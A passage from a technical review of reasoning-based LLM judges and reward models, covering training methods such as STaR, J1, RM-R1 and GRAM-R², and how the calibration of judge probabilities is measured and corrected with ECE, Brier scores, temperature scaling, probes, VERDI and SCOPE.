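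STaR-SFT scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, about the same as the 67.8% from prompting the untrained model to reason. STaR-DPO reached 73.9%, about the same as the verdict-only judge and the Bradley–Terry model. On RewardBench, it scored 81.9%, ahead of the verdict-only judge's 78.9%. STaR-Rationalizer matched STaR-DPO on UltraFeedback but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that the reasoning chains it was trained on were too unlike what the model would write on its own.

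The reasoning judges' scores are majority votes over 32 chains. Voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. If voting also added 3.8 points to STaR-DPO's RewardBench score, a single chain would score about 78.1%, slightly below the verdict-only judge. The case for reasoning is stronger after training on UltraInteract's maths, code and logic pairs. STaR-DPO then scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning category, compared with 70.8% for the verdict-only judge. That 16.4-point lead is much larger than the 4.9 points that voting added on RewardBench after this training.

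The loss that the imitating judges minimise also explains what happens to the probability. It has one term for the chain and one for the letter:

−log π(r | x) − log π(letter | x, r)

Because the chain almost always reveals the letter, the second term pushes the letter's probability towards 1, no matter how divided the labels are. The judge can reflect that division only through the first term, by learning to write chains for each side as often as the labels favour it.

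Filtering can distort that proportion. Suppose 73% of the labels on similar pairs favour the short answer, and 60% of the judge's chains do. A chain for the short answer has a 73% chance of passing the filter and a chain for the long answer only 27%. Among the chains that pass, the share for the short answer is then

(0.60 × 0.73) / (0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27) = 0.80

A judge that imitates these chains perfectly goes from 60% to 80%, then to 92% after a second round. Keeping exactly one correct judgment per pair would avoid this drift, because the proportion of chains would then equal the label frequency.

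### Rewarding correct verdicts

Since 2025, researchers have trained many reasoning judges with reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several reasoning chains for the same input and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues give J1 a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and −1.

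Such a reward doesn't lead to calibrated vote shares. If P is the probability that the judge chooses the short answer and q the share of labels that favour it, the expected reward with J1's scheme is

qP + (1 − q)(1 − P)

With q = 0.73, a judge whose votes match the label frequency receives an average reward of 0.61, while one that always chooses the short answer receives 0.73. The average reward is linear in P, so whenever q is above one half, it is highest at P = 1. RM-R1's objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the optimum below 1 but doesn't place it at q. If training reached that optimum, even an exact average over chains would therefore overstate how strongly the labels favour the winner.

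Whitehouse and colleagues trained the J1 judges from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and tested them on PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with pairs whose correct answer can be checked. A vote over 32 chains raised accuracy from 59.8% to 61.3% for the smaller judge and from 69.6% to 70.4% for the larger one, so their chains still disagreed on some pairs. Swapping the order of the responses also changed 36.8% of the smaller judge's verdicts and 21.9% of the larger one's on the checkable pairs. Rewarding the smaller judge only when it was right in both orders reduced its figure to 28.7%.

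J1's 22,000 training pairs each contain a good response and a deliberately worse one, such as an answer to an altered version of the question or a wrong solution to a maths problem, so the data offer little disagreement to learn from.

They also trained a pointwise J1, which reasons about one response and writes a score from 0 to 10. The order of the responses can't affect these scores, and averaging them over several chains reduces ties. The difference between two average scores may rank preferences by strength, but training doesn't fix its size, because the model earns the same reward whether the preferred response scores 1 point higher or 8. The size also depends on the format. When the researchers had a pairwise version write scores for both responses, it produced larger gaps than the pointwise version on the same benchmark.

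### A letter after a long argument

RM-R1 gives the reasoning the most structure. The judge first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and assesses both responses against it. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. In both cases, it then writes "A" or "B". Chen, Li and colleagues first trained the judge on about 8,700 examples of reasoning written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning.

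The researchers compared the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge with the same language model trained on the same preference data to give only the answer. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the reasoning judge scored 81.2% and the answer-only judge 77.4%. Training the answer-only judge on the reasoning examples first, and then to answer directly, raised its score only to 77.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning about the pair being judged. In another experiment, accuracy rose as the researchers increased the reasoning budget from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

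RM-R1 expresses its preference only as a letter. To measure the preference's strength, a developer could read the letter's probability, but that would mostly measure how clearly the argument before it reached a conclusion. The developer could instead sample many reasoning chains, but this would take a lot of compute with arguments this long.

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to GRAM without reinforcement learning. They trained a separate model on 40,500 preferences that humans had explained, so that it could justify a given label, and used it to write rationales for a million labelled pairs. They trained the judge to produce the rationale and then the letter. The judge then labelled new pairs in three rounds of half a million each, and the separate model again wrote the rationales.

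The 8-billion-parameter version of GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, while a verdict-only judge trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2% and 76.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since GRAM-R² also learned from the self-labelled pairs and the human explanations. Voting over 16 samples added only 0.4 points on RM-Bench and 0.6 on JudgeBench. The model's reasoning chains may rarely disagree, or they may disagree mostly on pairs where the majority is no more reliable than a single chain.

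In each round of labelling, GRAM-R² started with 750,000 pairs, removed badly formatted outputs, and kept the half million pairs where the judge's label had the highest confidence. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes close calls, which could teach the judge to give moderate probabilities.

GRAM-R² ranks several responses using only the verdict letter. To train another model, it uses the probability that a new response beats a reference response, as GRAM did. The formula for this reward, π(A | x), leaves out the rationale, even though the judge normally writes one. If the probability is averaged over many rationales, it is the quantity a developer wants. If it is measured after a single rationale, it will usually be close to 0 or 1. If it is measured before any rationale, it is a verdict-only probability, which may differ from the judgment the model would reach by reasoning.

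### Training on the average over chains

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* builds the average into the training objective. As described earlier, the judge thinks about one response at a time, and the probability of "Yes" becomes that response's score. Let Y_A and Y_B be these probabilities averaged over the chains for each response. The preference probability is then

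P(A beats B) = Y_A / (Y_A + Y_B)

Training minimises −log P for the preferred response, and the result depends on averaging over chains before taking the logarithm. In the example with ten chains, this gives a loss of −log 0.70 = 0.36 for a label of "A". Averaging the losses of the individual chains instead gives 1.39, almost all of it from the three chains that disagree with the label. Minimising this second loss pushes every chain towards the label, whereas the first loss allows chains to disagree as long as the overall probability is right. The first loss has its lowest expected value for a pair when P equals the label frequency, as it does for a verdict-only judge.

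The researchers estimate the gradient by sampling four reasoning chains per response and applying two weights. The first is the probability the judge currently assigns to the wrong preference, so training concentrates on pairs it gets wrong or barely right. The second divides the update among a response's chains in proportion to their "Yes" probabilities. Without the first weight, a 3-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on pairs testing helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on maths.

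For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the table compares this method with GRPO on correct verdicts and with the published RM-R1 model of the same size.

| Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over chains | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |
| Correct verdicts, GRPO | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| RM-R1 | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 |

The gap on maths is surprisingly large, given that RM-R1 at the same size scores 85.2% on RewardBench. The GRPO judge started without examples of the required format, which the researchers acknowledge can cause errors, but RM-R1 had such examples and did no better. The new method also differs from both by judging one response at a time, so the table doesn't show how much of its lead comes from averaging over chains.

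The log-odds of the resulting preference depend only on the ratio between the two responses' scores. Each score is a probability of "Yes" and can't exceed 1, so differences among good responses look small. Two good responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a preference of only 0.53, while two bad ones with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.67. The published accuracies come from one greedy chain per response, so they don't test whether the averaged probability matches how often people prefer the winner.

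## How well the probabilities are calibrated

Verdict-only training pushes a judge's probabilities towards the frequencies in its labels, while DPO and rewards for correct verdicts push them to be more extreme than those frequencies. Only measurement can show how far a finished judge is from calibration. Researchers first measured calibration on exam questions rather than comparisons of responses.

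### Exam questions before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave pretrained models multiple-choice questions with options labelled "(A)", "(B)" and so on, and compared the probability of each letter with how often it was correct. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated on BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

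When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A tie option in a judge's prompt might cause similar problems, since it also describes the other options instead of standing for one response.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this as the general pattern, but it cites OpenAI for the claim, so it isn't independent evidence.

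*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model: the pretrained one, one that was then trained to imitate example responses, and one that went through DPO after that. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and imitation use a proper loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and DPO doesn't.

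Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked very miscalibrated. They say this is unsurprising, because such training concentrates probability on whatever gets the most reward. Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations, so training had apparently multiplied the log-odds by roughly that factor on all three. At a factor of 2.5, a probability that should be 0.88 comes out as 0.993.

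A model that is well calibrated on multiple-choice exams may not be well calibrated on preferences, even though a comparison has the same form as a multiple-choice question. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) describes the method in those terms, with a letter for each candidate response. Exam questions have fixed answers and are common in pretraining text, which contains few comparisons of two chatbot responses that end with a letter. Comparing two long responses also introduces position bias, and part of the judge's uncertainty is about people's tastes.

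Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were less well calibrated when judging answers than when answering questions. When the models were asked whether an answer they had generated was true, they typically gave probabilities near 0.5, and these were poorly calibrated unless the prompt contained examples.

### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

A judge can also state a probability as a number. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared these stated probabilities with judgment-token probabilities on 490 pairs. The table sorts each kind of probability into five bins and shows how often response A won in each bin.

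| Probability for A | Stated, average | A won | Token, average | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The token probabilities were far too extreme. Where they averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time, so the judge's log-odds were almost nine times too large (3.9 instead of 0.45). The average error over the five bins was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for the probabilities the judge stated. The stated probabilities were also off, as A won less than half of the pairs at 0.69. In a separate test of scores for single responses, the judge's stated 95% intervals were right only 74% of the time.

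Those averages give every bin the same weight. Landesberg doesn't report how many pairs each bin holds, but most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. The errors in these two bins are 0.29 and 0.37, so the ECE would probably be higher than 0.27. The middle bins are also noisy. If they held 10% of the pairs, each would have about 16, and chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.1.

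The appendix with these results doesn't name the judge, but it was probably GPT-5, which Landesberg used for the pairwise comparisons in the same part of the paper. On the study's main set of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the labels 81% of the time. The near-certain token verdicts in the table were right only 61% to 69% of the time, so either the 490 pairs were much harder or a weaker model judged them.

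It is also unclear who or what supplied the labels. The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbot responses, but Llama models wrote the responses, including some that were deliberately bad, so the labels can't simply be Arena votes. Each response came with a reference score between 0 and 1 from an earlier project, apparently the one that *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes. That project's "oracle" cost 16 times as much as its judge, which sounds more like a larger language model than human annotators. If so, the table measures how well one model's probabilities predict another model's scores.

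Landesberg explains the gap by saying that a model asked for a letter is very confident even when it is wrong, while asking for a probability forces it to deliberate. But the prompt specifies a single number "with no explanation", so the judge didn't write out any deliberation. A model with hidden reasoning could deliberate before giving the number, but it could also do so before giving a letter.

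Another experiment in the paper counts against this explanation. On 300 prompts, step-by-step reasoning lowered the judge's accuracy at picking the best response from 39% to 35%, and the resulting score margins didn't show where a better label would help. Asking for an interval around each score kept accuracy the same and gave a weak signal, with a correlation of 0.10. Landesberg concludes that the signal comes from uncertainty, not deliberation.

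A simpler explanation is that the letter's probability and the stated number measure different things. Suppose a judge thinks A has a 60% chance of being better. If it always names the likelier winner, it will answer "A" every time, so the letter has a probability of 1, while the number it states can still be 0.6. Rewarding correct verdicts also favours this behaviour. If this explanation is right, the gap between the letter's probability and the stated number should be much smaller in a pretrained model that hasn't learned to commit to the likelier answer. Landesberg's data don't include such a model, so they can't be used to test this.

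### Overconfidence on pairs with a known answer

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided doubtful labels by using JudgeBench, where one response in each of the 350 pairs is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. They tested 14 models and measured confidence in three ways: the confidence the judge stated, the majority's share of ten verdicts at temperature 0.7, and, for eight models, the judgment-token probability. The table shows the results for these eight as percentages, with accuracy taken from the token test.

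| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, votes | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.1 | 42.6 | 42.3 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 48.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.4 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 28.0 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 23.4 | 64.6 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

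For the six judges from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1-nano, accuracy and token ECE add up to between 94 and 99. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, this sum is its average confidence. These judges therefore gave nearly all their judgments a probability close to 1, and their ECE mostly reflects how often they were wrong. Always reporting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. Only DeepSeek-R1's token probabilities did better, with a score of 0.13. The other judges' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.63.

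The votes agree closely with the token probabilities for most judges. The voting prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so if a judge doesn't reason first, its explanation can't affect the verdict, and the ten verdicts are samples from its letter probabilities. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probability for six of the eight judges. This agrees with Landesberg's result, although the improvement was only 6 to 15 points.

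Some of these accuracies are suspiciously low. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 23% of pairs, when a coin flip would be right on half. The study doesn't explain this, but it may have counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right response in both orders, in which case guessing would score 25%. The ECE would then exaggerate the overconfidence, because it would compare confidence in one letter with success on a stricter test. The judges that beat chance are therefore better evidence, and even GPT-4.1 has a gap of 34 points.

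DeepSeek-R1 is a surprising exception. Because it reasons before answering, its final letter should be almost certain, yet its average confidence was at most 85%, the sum of its accuracy and its ECE. Without details of how the researchers measured the probability of R1's letter, it is hard to say whether its reasoning left the answer uncertain or the measurement differed in some way.

### How confidence moves when the input changes

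A judge that is well calibrated on clean test pairs may not be on the messier inputs it gets in use. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how a reward model's confidence changes under ten kinds of perturbation, covering noise in the user's input and changes in the style of the responses. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to the response people preferred, so it can be below 0.5. Generative judges are one of the families of reward models the paper describes.

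Suppose a typo in the child's question lowers the sky judge's probability for the short answer from 0.95 to 0.80. The verdict stays the same, so a test of accuracy would miss the change. Zang and colleagues record this drop for every pair and calculate an effect size:

effect size = average drop / standard deviation of the drops

An average drop in confidence of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.5. A harmless perturbation should raise confidence as often as it lowers it, so the researchers randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times to see whether chance could produce such an average. A model fails the audit if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit the user sets. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so the method corrects for multiple tests.

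Zang and colleagues report that their audits found hidden weaknesses in reward models and that these weaknesses affected the results of alignment training. However, a drop in confidence can improve calibration. If the sky judge is right on 80% of similar pairs with or without typos, it becomes better calibrated when typos lower its probability from 0.95 to 0.80. The audit also measures changes in probability rather than log-odds, so it barely detects changes in near-certain verdicts. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 is a drop of about 3 in log-odds but only 0.019 in probability.

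### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A judge discriminates well if it gives right verdicts higher probabilities than wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. AUROC measures discrimination here as the chance that a random right verdict has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Doubling all of a judge's log-odds can ruin its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged.

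The Brier score depends on both. If we group verdicts by confidence, it equals

Brier = Σ_m w_m (conf_m − acc_m)² − Σ_m w_m (acc_m − acc)² + acc (1 − acc)

Here w_m is the share of verdicts in group m, conf_m and acc_m are the group's confidence and accuracy, and acc is the overall accuracy. The squared gaps between confidence and accuracy penalise miscalibration. The squared differences between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy measure discrimination and lower the score.

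Calibration alone is easy to achieve. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, which brought its ECE close to zero but left it guessing at random, with 25% accuracy. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which GPT-5-mini labelled the Humicroedit dataset. A fitted correction reduced the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.33 to 0.03, but the Brier score fell only from 0.34 to 0.235. Giving every label the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy (acc), would produce a Brier score of acc (1 − acc), which is never more than 0.25. Discrimination can therefore have lowered the corrected score by at most about 0.02, so the corrected confidence is little help in deciding which labels to trust.

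Kadavath and colleagues provide an example of good discrimination with poor calibration. They trained their largest model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using only trivia questions. On arithmetic, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.93 but a Brier score of 0.19. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.99 and cut the Brier score to 0.04. The trivia-trained predictor could already separate easy problems from hard ones, and its main fault was the scale of its probabilities.

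GPT-4.1's stated confidence in the study by Tian and colleagues is a similar case among judges. Its ECE was 26%, but its most confident verdicts were fairly reliable. For 38% of the pairs, it stated a confidence in the outermost tenths of the scale, almost certainly above 90% in most cases, and 83% of these verdicts were right. Since its overall accuracy was 63%, only 51% of the remaining verdicts were right, which is about what guessing would achieve. Mistral-Nemo was this confident on 89% of the pairs, but its accuracy on those pairs was 20%, the same as its overall accuracy, so its high confidence did not indicate a more reliable verdict.

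Ranking preferences by strength requires discrimination more than calibration. A correction that rescales a judge's probabilities but keeps their order can't fix the order of pairs that the judge has misranked.

### What noisy labels do to the measurement

A calibration test treats the reference label as the truth. Suppose a verdict has a probability c of being right and the label has an independent probability ℓ of being right. The two then agree with probability

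cℓ + (1 − c)(1 − ℓ)

| Chance that the verdict is right | Agreement, labels 90% right | Agreement, labels 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Errors in the test labels would make even a perfectly calibrated judge look overconfident, especially on its most confident verdicts. If 80% of the labels were right, verdicts with a probability of 0.95 would match the labels only 77% of the time, a gap of 0.18. Label smoothing causes the same shrinkage toward 0.5, but it affects training rather than the test.

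Label noise probably can't explain Landesberg's result. Token verdicts at 0.98 agreed with the labels only 61% of the time, so if noise were the cause, only about 61% of the labels would be right. No method could then agree with the labels much more often than that, but A won 76% of the time in a group of pairs selected by their stated probabilities. The noise would have to be concentrated in pairs with less extreme stated probabilities, which is possible but would leave part of the gap unexplained.

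When a label records one person's preference, a judge's disagreement with it may reflect a difference in taste rather than an error. A judge that correctly predicts the majority's choice can therefore look overconfident when it is scored against a single annotator's labels. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would also change with the number of annotators per pair, even if its probabilities stayed the same. With only one label per pair, we can't tell from the ECE whether a gap between the judge's probabilities and the labels comes from differences in taste or from the judge's mistakes.

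A second label for some of the pairs helps to estimate the noise. If each label is right with probability ℓ and their errors are independent, the two labels agree with probability ℓ² + (1 − ℓ)², so 68% agreement implies that each label is right 80% of the time. Objective labels like JudgeBench's avoid this problem, but they test a judge's ability to recognise a correct answer rather than to predict what people prefer.

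### Why studies get different results

Calibration can differ greatly between models, even on the same questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), 93% of GPT-4's answers to US medical licensing questions with an average probability of 0.96 were right, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. The studies by Landesberg and by Tian and colleagues used judges from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

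The effects of post-training and reasoning on calibration are hard to separate from other differences between models. On JudgeBench, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a token ECE of 7%, while its chat model V3 had 51%. But R1 was also right far more often, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for any judge that is usually confident. Neither study tested a judge before and after post-training, so the evidence that post-training harms calibration still comes mainly from questions with known answers.

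Measured calibration can depend as much on the difficulty of the pairs as on the judge. On Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's accuracy was 66% when the two reference scores were similar and 94% when they were far apart. A judge with those accuracies and a constant confidence of 0.97 would have an ECE of 0.31 on the close pairs and 0.03 on the clear ones. Adding easy pairs to a benchmark would therefore make the judge look much better calibrated.

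Averaging over both response orders also reduces overconfidence, because a verdict that flips with the order ends up near 0.5. Suppose a judge gives every verdict a confidence of 0.98. On 70 of 100 pairs, it picks the same response in both orders and is right 80% of the time. On the other 30, its choice depends on the order, and it gets half of them right in a single order. Its single-order accuracy is then 71%, and its ECE is 0.27. After averaging, the 30 pairs have a probability of 0.5 and add nothing to the ECE, while the other 70 still have a gap of 0.18 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE falls to 0.13. Landesberg describes no such averaging for the 490 pairs, so some of the overconfidence measured there may come from position bias.

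## Correcting the probabilities and deciding when to trust a verdict

Averaging over both response orders removes part of a judge's overconfidence. A developer with some labelled comparisons can also correct the probabilities, or leave them unchanged and work out which verdicts are reliable enough to keep.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T:

p_corrected = σ(d / T), where d is the log-odds

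Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for overconfident image classifiers. It divides a verdict's log-odds by a constant T. This is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, except that the developer fits T to labelled verdicts by trying many values and keeping the one with the lowest log loss. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 0.5. For example, a verdict at 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which T = 2 reduces to 1.47, so its corrected probability is 0.81.

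Temperature scaling divides the judge's logits by a positive number, which changes neither the verdicts nor their ranking by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. It can therefore improve a judge's calibration without making it any easier to tell which verdicts are wrong.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of verdicts by confidence only if it is applied after averaging over the two response orders. Suppose a judge's log-odds for one pair are 5 and −1 in the two orders, and for another pair 0.6 in both. The averaged probabilities are 0.63 and 0.65, so the second verdict is slightly more confident. If the developer applies T = 4 before averaging, the averaged probabilities become 0.61 and 0.54, and the first verdict is more confident.

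### Labels and new tasks

T is a single number, so fitting it takes little data, but a handful of labels is not enough. If a judge gives every verdict a probability of 0.95 and is right 81% of the time, fitting T amounts to estimating that 81%. With 100 labels, the corrected probability would fall between 0.74 and 0.89 in about 95% of samples. With 1,000 labels, the range would be 0.79 to 0.84.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried temperature scaling with very few labels. Their judge, JEV, is a commercial service from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each allowed label and no text. Its design isn't public, so its probabilities may not come from judgment tokens. The researchers fitted one temperature per benchmark, using 64 pairs for RewardBench and 32 for JudgeBench, and tested it on other items from the same benchmark. In HaluEval, the third benchmark, the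 judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer.

| Benchmark | Fitted T | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

The correction made the probabilities worse on two of the three benchmarks, even though the task hadn't changed. The improvement on HaluEval may be partly spurious. In a subset of 240 answers, a team member checked the 26 on which JEV and a stronger judge both disagreed with the label, and found that the evidence contradicted or failed to support 24 of the labels. A high temperature reduces the penalty for confidently disagreeing with a wrong label, so fitting the temperature to wrong labels favors a high value.

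Even a well-fitted temperature can be wrong on a new task. If verdicts at 0.95 are right 95% of the time on easy pairs and 81% of the time on hard ones, the easy pairs need T = 1 and the hard ones T = 2. A single temperature may not even suit all of one dataset. In Landesberg's comparison of stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs, the highest token probabilities would need a temperature of about 9 and the lowest about 4. Platt scaling handles such lopsided errors by adding a constant to the log-odds as well as scaling them, and the constant can change close verdicts.

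### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

A method can rank verdicts better only if it uses information that the final probability doesn't contain. One can look for that information by training a linear probe on the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes for judges that reason before giving their verdict.

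The judge first writes its reasoning, voicing any doubts as the prompt asks, and then gives its verdict. The researchers take the list of activations h at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the network, and calculate

confidence = w · h + b, limited to the range from 0 to 1

They leave the judge unchanged and choose the weights w and the constant b to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts whose correctness they know. Half the verdicts come from the PPE pairs with checkable answers and half from PPE's human preferences.

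The table compares the ECE of the probe, the judge's stated confidence, and a vote over ten reasoning chains. J1-Llama-70B is the larger judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained, and Qwen-32B is a general-purpose model.

| Test set | J1, stated | J1, votes | J1, probe | Qwen, stated | Qwen, votes | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.074 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
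| PPE, human preferences | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes weren't trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench. They did well on JudgeBench but worst of all on RewardBench, where the pairs are much easier. J1-Llama-70B is right on about 94% of RewardBench pairs but only 65% to 87% of PPE pairs, depending on the part of PPE, so a probe trained on PPE gives RewardBench verdicts too little confidence. Radharapu and colleagues call this conservative and argue that it suits high-stakes uses, but a developer who keeps only verdicts with confidence above 0.9 would throw away many correct ones. A temperature fitted to harder pairs causes the same problem for the same reason.

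The probes improved calibration much more than discrimination. On JudgeBench, their AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 over seven judges. They had the best score for five of the seven, but never by more than 0.02 over the next best method. The judges' highest token probability scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and temperature scaling changed these scores by at most 0.014. (With more than two possible tokens, it can reorder verdicts slightly.)

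A probe takes about a tenth of the computation of a ten-chain vote. But it requires access to the judge's activations, so in practice it only works with a model the developer runs. If the judge is trained further, the developer may need a new probe.

### Confidence from the reasoning text

If a judge reasons in writing, a program can also check whether the reasoning supports the verdict. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, do this for judges that verify claims against a source document, such as a summary against the original article. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims, check each one and then give an overall verdict. VERDI calculates three scores from the resulting text:

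- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side.
- Evidence grounding is the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

Suppose a judge checks the short explanation of the blue sky against an encyclopedia article. It confirms four claims, can't find the fifth, and concludes that the article supports the explanation. Alignment and margin are both 0.8. If it had reached the opposite verdict from the same checks, the margin would still be 0.8 but alignment would be only 0.2, a sign that something went wrong. If the judge quotes four passages of equal length and one is invented, evidence grounding is 0.75.

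A logistic regression combines these scores with four simple counts, such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the regression had an AUROC of 0.72 on SummEval, 0.74 on FEVER (general claims checked against Wikipedia) and 0.91 on SciFact (biomedical claims). The probability of the answer token had AUROCs of 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51 on the same datasets. The judge wrote its output in a structured data format, and at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999.

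The comparison is somewhat unfair to the token probability, because the researchers fitted VERDI to labelled data but used the token probability without fitting it. An AUROC of 0.37 means that wrong verdicts tended to have higher token probabilities than correct ones. Fitting could have reversed the signal, giving an AUROC of about 0.63. On FEVER, counting words like "not" and "never" reached an AUROC of 0.72, so the structure of the argument added little there.

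VERDI also depends on having something to verify. On the company's own data, it did best on factual checks, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.92 on three of them. On a check for overpromising, it scored 0.46, worse than chance, while the judge's stated confidence scored 0.74. The researchers didn't test preference comparisons, and the results may not apply to them. A judge choosing between two explanations for a ten-year-old has no source document to quote, and much of its reasoning is about tone and clarity.

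### Which models expose their probabilities

The choice of method depends on what the judge's provider makes available. According to Qi and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models returned no token probabilities as of March 2026, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them while reasoning was on. GPT-5.4 returned them only with its reasoning effort set to "none". Providers change their interfaces often, so developers should check the current documentation before choosing a method.

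A developer with an open-weight model can use all the methods above. If an interface returns only text, the developer can still use votes, stated confidence or the written reasoning. Temperature scaling also works on stated probabilities, although it can't separate verdicts that the judge gives the same round number.

### SCOPE: a limit on errors among accepted verdicts

A developer who only wants to discard unreliable verdicts may not need accurate probabilities. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the developer choose a target error rate, such as 10%, then sets a threshold so that the accepted verdicts meet that rate on average. The judge gives no verdict on the remaining pairs.

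SCOPE starts from the order-averaged probability p and converts it to an entropy:

s = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A pair with probabilities of 0.993 and 0.269 in the two orders has an average of 0.631 and an entropy of 0.66, so SCOPE treats it as nearly undecided. A pair with an average of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20. Entropy always falls as the winner's probability rises, so accepting verdicts with an entropy below 0.20 is the same as accepting those whose winner has a probability above 0.95. The benefit therefore comes from averaging the two orders, not from the entropy formula.

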